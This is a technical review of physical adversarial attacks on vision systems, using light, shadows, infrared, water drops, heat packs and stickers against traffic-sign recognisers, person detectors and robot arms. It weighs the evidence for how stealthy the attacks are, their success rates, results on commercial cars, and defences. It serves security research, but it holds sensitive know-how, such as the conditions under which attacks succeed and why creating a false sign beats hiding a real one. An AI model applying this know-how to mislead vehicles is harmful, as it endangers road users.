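Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Of the 20 that described their attack as natural or stealthy, 11 included no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people.

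*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of how realistic laser-beam and shadow attacks look, though it also presents a rival attack, which uses a program to add cracks, rust and dirt to pictures of road signs. The researchers asked 32 people to rate pictures from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Each participant rated ten groups of pictures without knowing which method had produced each picture.

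| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 |
| Simulated wear and tear | 3.66 |
| Laser beam | 2.17 |
| Shadow | 1.66 |

Shadows are common in nature, but participants found the shadow attacks less realistic than the laser beams. This is good evidence that an attack doesn't necessarily look natural just because it imitates something natural. Zhong and colleagues call their shadow attack "stealthy" in their paper's title, and even Irshad and colleagues describe attacks with light as highly stealthy elsewhere in their paper.

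However, participants could examine the images more closely than a driver glancing from a car, since they had unlimited time and 17 of the 32 had a background in computer vision. The beams and shadows were also computer-generated, so photographs of real ones might have been rated more realistic. A low realism rating doesn't show that a driver would notice the shadow or respond to it.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a test that is closer to a driver's situation. The attack uses a roadside canopy with two long slots. Sunlight through the slots makes two bright stripes in the canopy's shadow, and lane-detection software can mistake the stripes for lane markings.

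The researchers showed 60 licensed drivers videos from a driving simulator. They told them the study was about driving videos in different weather and asked them to press the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. The drivers missed the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. In clear-day videos without the attack, they did not press the space bar in 86% of trials.

On the clear day, participants reacted in 20% of trials with the attack and 14% without it. If each person saw each video once, the difference is about four people and could be chance. (The study's summary gives an overall miss rate of 83.6%, but the average of 80% and 85% is 82.5%.) The results support the claim that the stripes are inconspicuous, but they don't show why. Someone who pressed nothing may have overlooked the stripes or seen them and taken them for ordinary sunlight.

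The simulated car moved at only 8 to 10 km/h with no other traffic, which gave participants plenty of time to look at the road. But they didn't have to steer, and 88% were under 28. Drivers on a real road might react differently.

The researchers limit their claim to what drivers notice, and don't claim that the canopy is hidden or that nobody could identify the attacker. They calculated that in five American cities, for a typical road direction, the sun would be in a suitable position for 2% to 4% of daylight hours with a canopy five metres up, and 9% to 17% with one ten metres up. The stripes would therefore be absent for most of the day, but an investigator could still find the canopy.

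Li and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 126 participants viewed simulated pictures of vehicles for 2.5 seconds each and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5. Some of the vehicles carried patterns from five camouflage attacks. Clean vehicles averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. These attacks change a vehicle's surface instead of its lighting, so the scores don't apply to attacks that use projectors or shadows.

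Changing the viewing distance, angle or brightness raised naturalness ratings by up to 35%, and the attacks looked more natural from farther away. In some conditions, the naturalness ranking of two attacks reversed. A single well-chosen photograph in a paper is therefore weak evidence that an attack is hard to notice.

How natural an attack looks also depends on what it is compared with. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people made 1,953 judgements about whether pictures were "natural and realistic". They accepted 80.7% of the pictures with camouflaged patterns, 77.3% of those with faint digital noise and 19.0% of those with an ordinary adversarial patch. Participants saw only these three kinds of altered picture, so it is unclear how often they would have accepted a clean one. Li and colleagues tested the same camouflage method and found it far less natural than clean vehicles.

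Two studies of driver assistance examined whether people would act. One, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), describes an attack that uses a printed patch on the road. The researchers asked 100 online participants when they would take over the driving, without telling them that the study concerned attacks. Even with the most visible of three patches, fewer than 25% chose to take over before the attack took effect.

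In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), participants watched the camera's picture on a monitor and reported whether they noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control. More than 75% found randomly generated patches conspicuous, but fainter optimised patches were nearly imperceptible. The study used patches, so it can't show how drivers would react to a projection, or whether someone watching a camera feed would take drops on the lens for rain.

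## What the reported success rates mean for a working system

An attack does harm only if a system acts on the wrong answer. Most published success rates count only the pictures or video frames that a model got wrong, but a car or robot usually processes many frames before it acts.

### The attacks side by side

The table gives the worst and best results for at least one attack from each group of experiments. The last column gives the results without optimisation. For SLAP and the shadow attack, that column covers only the undisturbed sign, so it can't show how much the optimisation contributed.

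| Attack | What changes | Attacker's access | Test | Conditions | Worst to best result | Without optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One projected square | Light on a toy | Black-box | Physical | 10 toys | 0 to 97 points of confidence lost | White light: 0 to 98 points lost |
| SLAP | Light on a stop sign | White-box | Physical | 4 models, 5 light levels | 0.4% to 100% of frames | No projection: few misses |
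| Shadow | Light on a sign | Black-box | Digital | 2 models, 4 strengths | 66.7% to 100% | No shadow: 1% wrong or less |
| Laser beam | Light across a photograph | Black-box | Digital | 1 or 200 search starts | 72.8% to 95.1% | Same beam on every picture: 34.0% to 58.9% wrong |
| MSLA | Triangle of light on a photograph | Black-box | Digital | 4 CLIP models | 62 to 82 points of accuracy lost | Not tested |
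| SILA | Brightness of a home | Black-box | Simulated | 6 pairs of agent and task | 47.3% to 100% | Random brightness: 12.2% to 75.0% |
| FLARE | Spotlight on a robot arm's workspace | Black-box | Simulated | 3 task sets, SmolVLA | 100% of tasks failed in each set | Random spotlight: 77.6% to 92.2% failed |
| Near-infrared squares | Infrared light on a sign | Black-box | Digital | 6 numbers of squares | 85.7% to 93.8% | Random squares: 39.1% to 49.9% |
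| Near-infrared squares | Infrared light on a sign | Black-box | Physical, still camera | 43 pairs of goal and position | 50% to 100% | Not tested |
| GhostStripe | Flickering light on a sign | White-box | Physical, moving car | 2 versions | 81.5% to at least 89.5% of frames | Random stripes: almost 0% |
| Real water drops | Glass in front of the camera | None needed | Physical | 3 image sets | 54% to 92% of images | Nobody chose the positions |
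| AdvRain | Simulated drops | White-box | Digital | 2 models, 6 settings | 19 to 63 points of accuracy lost | Random drops: 3 points lost in one example |
| AdvIB | Heat from packs | Black-box | Digital | 42 settings | 9.9% to 76.8% | Random blocks: 6.1% to 74.2% |
| AdvIB | Heat from packs | Black-box | Physical | 28 positions | 40.8% to 100% | Not tested |
| Aerogel coat | Heat through a coat | White-box | Physical | Indoors and outdoors | 76.9% to 80.1% missed | Random squares: 23.0% to 26.5% missed |

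### How much does optimisation add?

Dividing the random result by the optimised one gives a rough measure of how much of an attack's effect comes from plain disturbance. The next table gives this ratio for the attacks that have a suitable comparison. The figures for the toys, the robot arm and the coat exclude errors that occurred without any attack.

| Attack and measure | Random | Optimised | Random as share of optimised |
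|---|---|---|---|
| Projected square, average loss on the six affected toys | 64.5 points | 66.0 points | 98% |
| AdvIB, seven blocks, people hidden | 44.6% | 49.2% | 91% |
| FLARE, average loss on SmolVLA's three task sets | 61.1 points | 76.3 points | 80% |
| Near-infrared, signs hidden from a detector | 67.4% | 98.3% | 69% |
| Near-infrared, signs misclassified | 45.4% | 90.6% | 50% |
| SILA, average over six pairs of agent and task | 27.8% | 64.4% | 43% |
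| Aerogel coat, extra misses indoors | 19.4 points | 73.0 points | 27% |
| AdvRain, one example | 3 points | 60 points | 5% |
| GhostStripe, basic version | almost 0% | 81.5% | almost 0% |

Almost any light would have misled the system about the toys. With AdvIB, eight randomly placed blocks hid 50.3% of people and seven optimised ones hid 49.2%, so one extra block helped about as much as the whole search. The search made more difference to average precision, which fell to 55.8% with the eight random blocks and to 39.8% with the seven optimised ones.

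These success rates also depend on the settings researchers choose. In the near-infrared test on a detector, random patterns of 64 squares hid 45.2% of signs, and optimised ones hid 96.2%. With 768 squares, random patterns hid 84.9% and optimised ones hid 100%. Optimisation therefore added 51 percentage points with 64 squares and 15 with 768.

Most of these shares probably understate what random disturbance can do, as with the room lighting, because the search had more attempts than the random versions did. AdvRain's low share comes from a single random arrangement, although Guesmi and colleagues present it as a comparison with natural rain. GhostStripe and the coat give better evidence that optimisation matters, because the researchers tested random versions with real equipment.

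If random lamps or warm patches cause most of the errors, ordinary lamps and warm objects may cause some too, without any attacker. If they cause few of the errors, the danger comes mainly from someone with the skill and access to run the search. This second case includes targeted attacks and faint projections. Huang and Ling note that subtle light isn't enough to fool a classifier unless the attacker accounts for how the projector and camera change it.

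### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The percentages in the first table are shares of different things, so ranking them by best result would be misleading. The coat's miss rate covers every test image of the wearer, while AdvIB's success rate covers only people whom the detector found before the attack. When Hu and colleagues tried their physical photographs on a second detector, Faster R-CNN, they narrowed the group further, to photographs that had already fooled YOLOv3. At 5.4 metres and 120°, 93.5% of these also fooled Faster R-CNN. But only 40.8% of the cases at that position had fooled YOLOv3, so the blocks may have worked against Faster R-CNN in as few as 38% of all cases there.

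A 90% success rate on video would also mean something different in each test, because the tests counted frames differently. A single bad frame was enough in the water-drop test, while L-HAWK used its best 50 frames and the shadow test counted every frame.

Researchers also choose which pictures to attack. Hu and colleagues took their 1,011 thermal images from a set of 10,228, leaving out those in which people appeared small. Nichols and Jasper found that distance and angle alone greatly changed their classifier's scores, so they moved each toy until it got the highest score before switching on the projector. This makes the effect of the light easier to measure, but the results don't show how often the classifier would have failed on a toy in an ordinary position.

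Any attack looks strong against an old or small model. Nichols and Jasper themselves acknowledge that if the model is poor, nobody can separate the strength of the attack from the weakness of the model. Many of the other studies target YOLOv3, which dates from 2018.

The researchers' own comparisons are often no more reliable. Hu and colleagues compared AdvIB's physical success rate of 93.0% from the front with 64.8% for HOTCOLD Block. The AdvIB camera recorded 352 by 264 pixels and the HOTCOLD Block camera 160 by 120, so the second detector received far less detailed images of the packs. The distances also differed.

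A better method is to run rival attacks on the same pictures. Zimmer and colleagues adapted HOTCOLD Block's search to their infrared simulation, along with a white-box method that optimises the shape and location of a patch. The success rates were 82.6% for HOTCOLD Block's search, 74.6% for the white-box method and 95.1% for their own near-infrared search. This comparison still seems uneven, because both rivals used an average of exactly 200 trial images, which suggests a fixed limit of 200, while the near-infrared search could apparently use up to 1,000.

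Later papers also introduce errors when they summarise earlier ones. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) gives SLAP's success rates as 100% for classifiers and 77% for detectors, with the projector 1 to 12 metres from the sign. Those rates come from the road test, in which the car was 7 to 18 metres away. The 1 to 12 metre range is the camera's distance from the sign in the lecture theatre, where the projector stood two metres from the sign. *Adversarial Color Projection* (2022) lists AdvRain as a physical attack, although all of AdvRain's results come from software.

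### From a misread frame to an action

A recognition error usually passes through several more steps before the system acts on it, and these can absorb the error or make it last longer. One step, tracking, links detections of the same object from frame toframe. A tracker typically keeps an object for up to about three seconds after the detector loses it. If an attack hides a sign for half a second, the tracker may still keep track of it. But the tracker can also keep a false object for three seconds, and a car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres in that time.

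Some cars keep signs in memory for much longer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had stood. Three of the four car models they tested still had the sign in memory after a full minute, and cleared it only once the car had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

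This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work all the way along the approach. It makes it easier to create a false one, because a single convincing moment may be enough. Wang and colleagues estimate the success rate of a hiding attack against such a system as

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from which the model normally detects the sign, divided into $n$ equal stretches. $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack hides the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time the system needs to memorise a sign. The exponent is the number of chances the system gets in each stretch. For a false sign, the formula becomes

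$$\mathrm{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$$

Suppose an attack works in half of all frames, independently of the other frames, and the system checks five frames on each approach. A hiding attack has to work in all five, so it succeeds in $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of approaches. A false sign only has to be recognized once, so that attack succeeds in about 97%.

One printed-sticker attack, RP2, hid a stop sign in an average of 56.8% of frames within 30 metres, but in only 10.0% between five and ten metres. At 30 mph (48 km/h), with one second needed to memorise the sign, the formula gives 15%. Wang and colleagues got 6.6% by averaging over several speeds and shorter memorising times.

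The formula can even reverse a ranking. Another printed attack, SIB, has one version that hides a stop sign and another that creates one. On single frames, with white-box access, the hiding version was about three times as successful as the creating version. With memory included, the hiding version's success rate was 45.1% and the creating version's was 87.6%.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the near-infrared hiding attack, which hid the sign in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7% at 30 km/h. If those rates held throughout the last 30 metres and the car needed one second to memorise a sign, the attack would succeed in about 9% of approaches at 10 km/h and 57% at 30 km/h. It would succeed less often at the lower speed because the car would have almost 11 seconds to detect the sign instead of 3.6.

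These estimates are probably too low, because the formula treats each chance to detect the sign as independent. Suppose a pattern hides the sign in every frame on 80% of approaches and in no frames on the rest. It hides the sign in 80% of frames overall and defeats the memory on 80% of approaches, but the formula would give 33% for five independent chances. Real attacks probably lie between these extremes, and researchers could find out where by reporting how many whole approaches succeeded.

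If a car remembers the signs it has read, which of L-HAWK's published figures matter depends on whether the attack hides a sign or creates one. The result for the best 50 frames is a poor measure of how well the attack hides a stop sign, because the car can read the sign in any of the other 250. If the attack creates a false sign, 50 good frames may be enough.

When an attack makes the car misread a sign, the outcome depends on which reading the system keeps. Wang and colleagues explain that if the system keeps the first reading, the attack must work while the sign is still far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the speed limit the car adopts depends on what it reads in the last stretch before the sign. The shadow that turned "25" into "35" in 95.9% of frames would probably work under either rule, at least over the distance in the video. The outcome would be less predictable for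 an attack whose wrong label keeps changing.

A map can correct a misread sign if it records the correct one. Zimmer and colleagues object that maps are often missing or out of date for new roads, construction zones and indoor sites. They add that a car that detects a 20 km/h sign where the map lists 80 will probably brake. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the map prevents speeding but not a sudden stop. An outdated map can also make the car keep using the old limit after its camera has read the new sign correctly.

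Other sensors help more with objects than with signs. Radar may detect a pedestrian the thermal camera misses, but it can't read the number on a speed limit sign. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that combining sensors can also amplify a camera error, as can the software that plans the vehicle's path. They see a particular risk in systems that turn camera images directly into steering or movement, because a mistake then reaches the controls with few checks. In the room-lighting attack, for example, one wrong turn changed everything the agent saw next.

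### Printed stickers on four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues also tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They chose three attacks that had already fooled unfamiliar recognition models in physical tests: RP2, SIB and FTE. All three use printed stickers on a sign to hide it from the recognition system. The study did not test projections, lasers, shadows, water drops or thermal packs.

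The four cars came from a list of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers don't reveal which four. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both. The team used two research models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to make each sticker pattern, without access to the cars' own software. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

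| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original study | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original studies. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. FTE had by far the best published rate and had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here. Poor copies probably don't explain the failures. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had released the code, but on the original research models, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published rates, and their SIB did better than the original.

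Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed, but it can't be the only one. The one car that didn't remember signs for 20 seconds or more also resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that the stickers fooled did remember stop signs. The scoring may have had an effect similar to memory, because an attack counted as failed if the car displayed a stop sign at any point before passing the real one. The cars' recognition models may also differ too much from the research models the team used to make the stickers.

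The sample is small. Wang and colleagues say they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its three runs always agreed. An exact binomial interval still works in that case, but it is wide. Three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. The 84 failed runs taken together are much better evidence that these stickers rarely work on such cars.

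The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes sales of all five listed brands, although the researchers tested only four. If Toyota was the untested brand, the share drops to about 19%. The estimate also assumes that every car of a brand recognises signs the same way as the one model tested.

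The 6.67% comes from tests with stickers and should not be used as an estimate for attacks with light. The tests took place on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, where a projector that adds 2,000 lux would brighten a sign by at most 8%. The near-infrared measurements stopped at 6,000 lux. Attacks with light would have a much better chance at dusk, and the sticker tests don't show how a commercial car would respond to them. The study also left out attacks that turn one sign into another, which are the main aim of the shadow and near-infrared experiments.

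Some cars may be easier to fool. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in real driving conditions, and describes this as the first successful physical attack on such a system.

### Light, drops and heat on commercial products

A few of the earlier experiments did use light against commercial products, including a Tesla Model 3, two other production cars, an iPhone, a home security camera and Google's image-recognition service. They show commercial products aren't immune, but each covers only one or a few.

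Tests of most of the other attacks used at most a commercial camera, not a finished product. Zimmer and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all gave their pictures to research models, so their results don't show what a finished product would do with the same pictures after any tracking, memory or checks against other sensors.

Researchers staged all of these tests, so the results provide no evidence about whether or how often anyone has used light, water drops or thermal packs against a working system.

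## Defences and what they cost

A camera system can resist these attacks at several points, from the light entering the lens to the decision based on the image. Changes to the camera protect any model that uses its images, but each change works against only a few attacks. Software defences are easier to add to existing cameras, but most of those described below reduce errors without eliminating them.

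### Filters, shutters and clean lenses

Zimmer and colleagues accept that an infrared-cut filter would completely mask the pattern from their lamp, but they consider it impractical because cameras would perform worse at night and detect lane markings less reliably. Fitting filters would also cost a noticeable amount, they argue, because Tesla alone sold over 600,000 electric cars in the United States in 2023, each with several cameras. They took these drawbacks from earlier publications rather than measuring them.

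Price is a weak reason to leave out an infrared-blocking filter, since most ordinary cameras already contain one. If a filter cost a dollar and a car had eight cameras, the filters would add $8 to the price of the car. Poorer night vision is a better reason, but the size of the loss probably depends on the headlights. Halogen lamps emit a lot of near-infrared light and white LEDs emit almost none, so a filter would reduce night vision less on a car with LED headlights.

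Surveillance cameras avoid the problem by removing the filter at night. The same design would give a car little protection, because the camera would remove its filter at dusk, just as the attack began to work. The infrared lamp produced clear patterns only in ambient light of up to about 1,100 lux. Zimmer and colleagues also tried covering the sign with a film that absorbs infrared, but the film made the sign harder to recognise in ordinary light.

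A global shutter prevents the stripes from a flickering lamp, but the memory it needs makes the sensor more expensive. The lamp could still make some frames brighter than others, and a global shutter does not stop pulses from disrupting the merging of several exposures. A camera with a rolling shutter can instead use a longer exposure. The stripe attack failed at an exposure of 1/250 of a second in both the mug and the road-sign experiments, but an exposure that long can blur a moving scene and overexpose a bright one.

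Wiping the lens removes water, but it won't remove a scratch and may not remove a sticker. A car could detect that something is covering the lens, because a mark stays at the same place in the picture while the scene moves. If one region never shows a sharp edge during a minute of driving (1,800 frames at 30 frames a second) while the regions around it do, something is probably in front of it. This check should work for drops that strongly blur the scene. Faint printed dots would be harder to find because they tint the picture and leave most edges visible.

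### Cleaning up the picture

Guesmi and colleagues suggest that a rain-removal program could protect a classifier against AdvRain's simulated drops, but they did not test one. Such a program has to find the drops and then use the surrounding image to estimate what each one hides. A wrong estimate is harmless in a patch of sky, but in the first digit of a speed limit it could produce a clean, convincing picture of the wrong sign.

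In the UPPA study, Hu and colleagues tested this kind of repair on thermal images, using inpainting to fill in the area of the cold patches. The attack success rate (ASR) against YOLOv3 fell from 86.21% to 66.09%, so the detector still missed about two-thirds of the people it had found without the patches. They explain that the patches are smooth and overlap the body, so removing them can also damage the heat pattern the detector needs. They describe the inpainting as "non-blind", which usually means that the program is given the area to repair. If so, a real system would have a harder task, because it would have to find the patches first.

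Zimmer and colleagues tested two kinds of smoothing as defences against their near-infrared squares. Local smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and non-local smoothing draws on a larger region. In software tests at 10 lux, local smoothing reduced the attack success rate from 95.16% to 61.77%, and non-local smoothing reduced it to 67.72%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 98.76% to 96.56% and 95.35%, respectively.

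Much of the pattern survives because the filter removes isolated dark squares but leaves parts of those that touch. Suppose the filter sets each pixel to the median of the three-by-three window around it. For any pixel in an isolated dark square of two by two pixels, the window contains four dark pixels and five bright ones, so the median is bright and the square disappears. If two such squares touch side by side, the windows around the middle pixels contain six dark pixels, so those pixels stay dark. The main attack blocked 192 of 256 positions, so most of its squares touched others.

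These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. The instructions for repeating the experiment show that the researchers reused patterns they had made for the unprotected classifier. An attacker who ran the search on the smoothed pictures would probably do better.

### Counting the shapes on a sign

Zimmer and colleagues therefore designed a detector for their own attack. A normal traffic sign contains few shapes, while the infrared pattern adds many edges and patches. The detector passes a picture of the sign to Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides pictures into regions, and rejects the picture if the number of regions exceeds a threshold.

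The researchers tested it on photographs from their physical experiments.

| Test | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures | Threshold | Clean pictures accepted | Attacks that got through | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still camera | 54 | 400 | 22 shapes | 100% | 2.05% | 99% |
| Moving car | 476 | 1,158 | 9 shapes | 96.63% | 25.3% | 85% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacked pictures that raise an alarm:

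$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In the moving car, the program caught about 865 of the 1,158 attacked pictures and wrongly rejected about 16 clean ones, giving a precision of 98.2%, a recall of 74.7% and an F1 score of 85%. The headline figure of 99% applies only to the still camera. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the drop to pictures taken from up to 30 metres away, where the sign is small and hard to divide into regions.

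The high precision also depends on a test set with more attacked pictures than clean ones. On a real road, nearly every sign is normal. If one picture in 1,000 were attacked, a million pictures would produce about 750 correct alarms and 33,600 false ones, so roughly 98 of every 100 alarms would be false. Braking at every alarm would be dangerous, although a car could wait for several alarms in a row before braking.

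The researchers chose the thresholds using the same photographs they tested the program on, so it may do worse on new photographs. The best threshold also changed from 22 to 9 between the tests, so a working system would need a rule for choosing it, perhaps based on the size of the sign in the picture.

They report no test of an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could penalise the number of separate shapes during the search, which would favour patterns made of a few large connected areas. These might fool the classifier less often, but how much less is unknown. The program also needs a picture of the sign, and it may not get one if the attack hides the sign from the system's object detector.

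Zimmer and colleagues conclude that their program beats the other defences by a wide margin. The comparison is uneven because they tested their program on photographs but tested the others on simulated images at 10 lux, the setting most favourable to the attacker.

Some existing checks don't suit this attack. PatchCleanser covers parts of a picture in turn and checks whether the label changes. The cover must be larger than the disturbance, but the infrared pattern extends over the whole sign, so the cover would have to hide all of it. Covering a digit would also make a normal speed limit ambiguous. Another check detects speckle, the grainy pattern that laser light leaves when it reflects off a surface. An infrared lamp doesn't produce strong speckle, so this check would work only against lasers. A third approach detects labels that change between frames, but the targeted attack produced the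 same wrong label in all but one of 163 frames.

### Retraining on attacked pictures

Adversarial training teaches the model to give the right answer despite the attack. Watanabe and colleagues write the general aim as

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_w(T(x;\phi)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters of the model $f_w$, $T(x;\phi)$ is the picture $x$ with a disturbance whose settings are $\phi$, $y$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. The inner part looks for the disturbance that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce that error. Finding the worst disturbance for every picture at every step takes too long for large models, so researchers often train on random or ready-made disturbances instead.

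The table compares models before and after retraining. The clean score is average precision (AP) for the thermal detector in the first row and accuracy for the classifiers.

| Disturbance | Test | ASR before | ASR after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and cold blocks (AdvIB) | Software | 49.2% | 14.9% | 90.7% | 95.4% |
| Cold pattern (UPPA) | Software | 86.21% | 28.16% | Not given | Not given |
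| Near-infrared squares | Software | 95.16% | 62.89% | 98.76% | 98.67% |
| Drops, everyday objects | Software | 64.5% | 29.0% | 76.13% | 73.37% |
| Drops, everyday objects | Real water | 92% | 69% | 76.13% | 73.37% |
| Drops, Chinese road signs | Software | 72.6% | 18.2% | 98.11% | 99.67% |
| Drops, Chinese road signs | Real water | 54% | 27% | 98.11% | 99.67% |
| Drops, German road signs | Software | 66.6% | 23.5% | 97.52% | 98.99% |
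| Drops, German road signs | Real water | 59% | 37% | 97.52% | 98.99% |

For AdvIB, Hu and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 with randomly placed blocks and then attacked the new detector. AP under attack rose from 39.8% to 80.7%, and the search used an average of 901.6 trial images instead of 472.8. The search was limited to about 1,000 images, so it often ended without success, and an attacker with more attempts might succeed more than 14.9% of the time. The team did not test the retrained detector on people wearing real packs, which had fooled the original detector far more often than the simulated blocks did.

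In the UPPA study, Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could adapt to the defence. When they searched for a new pattern against the retrained detector, the attack success rate rose from 28.16% to 36.89%, which would fit 29 and 38 out of 103 people. Most of the protection therefore remained, although a longer search might weaken it further.

The raindrop results are the only ones in the table that include a physical test. Liu and colleagues added artificial drops to a random half of the training pictures in each round. The protection carried over to real water but was weaker there than in software on all three sets of images. Some of this gap may arise because the researchers counted an attack with real drops as successful if a single frame in five seconds was misread. If each video contains 150 independent frames, retraining cut the share of misread frames by roughly half or more,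 from about 1.7% to 0.8% for everyday objects, from 0.5% to 0.2% for Chinese signs and from 0.6% to 0.3% for German signs. The reported attack success rate for everyday objects fell less steeply, from 92% to 69%.

Retraining lowered accuracy on clean pictures of everyday objects by 2.8 percentage points but raised it on both sets of road signs, perhaps because the artificial drops acted as extra training data for the signs. These results suggest that a sign recogniser can be protected against drops without losing accuracy in dry weather.

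To resist an attack, though, a model usually has to train on that kind of disturbance. Liu and colleagues also attacked three classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist small changes to individual pixels. Generated raindrops fooled them in 52.4% to 63.4% of cases, compared with 47.6% to 58.8% for three ordinary classifiers.

### A robot that learned to ignore colour

Retraining can also remove an ability that the usual tests don't measure. Watanabe and colleagues trained the robot-arm model SmolVLA on randomly recoloured pictures to protect it against their spotlight. The changes covered every hue, colour saturation up to four times normal, and brightness from a fifth to three times normal.

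In simulation, retraining seemed to solve the problem. Under the optimised spotlight, the retrained model completed 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of tasks in the three sets, while the original model completed none. In normal light, the retrained model completed 79.4%, 89.8% and 50.2%, which was close to the original model's results on two sets and about eight points lower on the third.

The researchers then removed colour from the camera images. The original model's success rates fell from 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% to 0%, 10.0% and 0%. The retrained model scored 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8%, almost the same as with colour. It had learned to use only shape and position, which didn't show in the simulated tasks because they can be solved without colour. The original model's drop is harder to interpret, since grey pictures were also unlike anything it had seen in training.

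The problem became clear when a real robot arm had to choose between a red and a blue ball. The table also includes ChromaGuard, a version of the training that changes saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but not hue.

| Model and training | Single ball, normal light | Single ball, spotlight | Red or blue, normal light | Red or blue, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, ordinary | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
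| SmolVLA, random colours | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, ordinary | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, random colours | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

In normal light, SmolVLA trained on random colours succeeded in 39 of 80 trials and picked up the wrong ball in 37, about what a coin toss would give. With ordinary training, it had picked up the wrong ball only twice. The retrained robot improved in both kinds of light when tested on the single ball, so an operator who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

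ChromaGuard fixed this for SmolVLA, which then never chose the wrong ball in normal light. On a harder choice between red and pink objects, it succeeded 82.5% of the time in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight. The model trained on random colours succeeded 50.0% of the time in normal light. The coloured lamps do shift hues, so ChromaGuard succeeded without training on an exact copy of the attack.

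The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ are less encouraging. With ordinary training and normal light, it succeeded 38 times and chose the wrong ball 35 times, so its choices were already close to chance. With ChromaGuard the counts were 41 and 39. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the model's original training is the cause. ChromaGuard still made $\pi_{0.5}$ much more resistant to the spotlight, but the only evidence that it preserves colour recognition comes from SmolVLA. The researchers did not test lights that change over time or an attacker who adapts to the robot's responses.

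### Correcting a driving model without retraining

Some methods try to make an already trained model use the picture better. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Mammen, Mammen and colleagues tested one such method, visual evidence augmentation (VEA), on five models with up to 10 billion parameters. VEA uses the model's attention, its internal weighting of parts of the picture, to strengthen the regions that seem relevant to the question.

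The researchers added glare, fog, motion blur and marks on the lens in software. The glare was a bright, soft-edged spot at a random position, and the lens marks were two to four strongly blurred ovals. The researchers did not search for disturbances that would mislead the models, so the experiment covers ordinary bad conditions, not attacks. The table gives accuracy on 1,117 questions about street scenes, with the change from VEA in brackets.

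| Model | Clean | Glare | Lens marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% (−0.2) | 29.5% (+5.4) | 40.9% (+0.5) |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% (+1.3) | 36.4% (+0.7) | 37.2% (+0.5) |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% (−0.8) | 29.8% (−0.5) | 36.3% (+0.1) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% (−4.0) | 37.2% (−2.4) | 44.7% (−3.8) |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% (+8.0) | 45.1% (+3.2) | 43.6% (+8.5) |

VEA recovered part of what Qwen lost to glare, but it made LLaVA worse in all three conditions. Alpamayo, a model designed for driving, gained 8.5 points with marks on the lens. It gained almost as much on clean pictures, so VEA mostly made it better at the questions overall. The gap between clean and marked pictures shrank only from 6.4 to 5.9 points.

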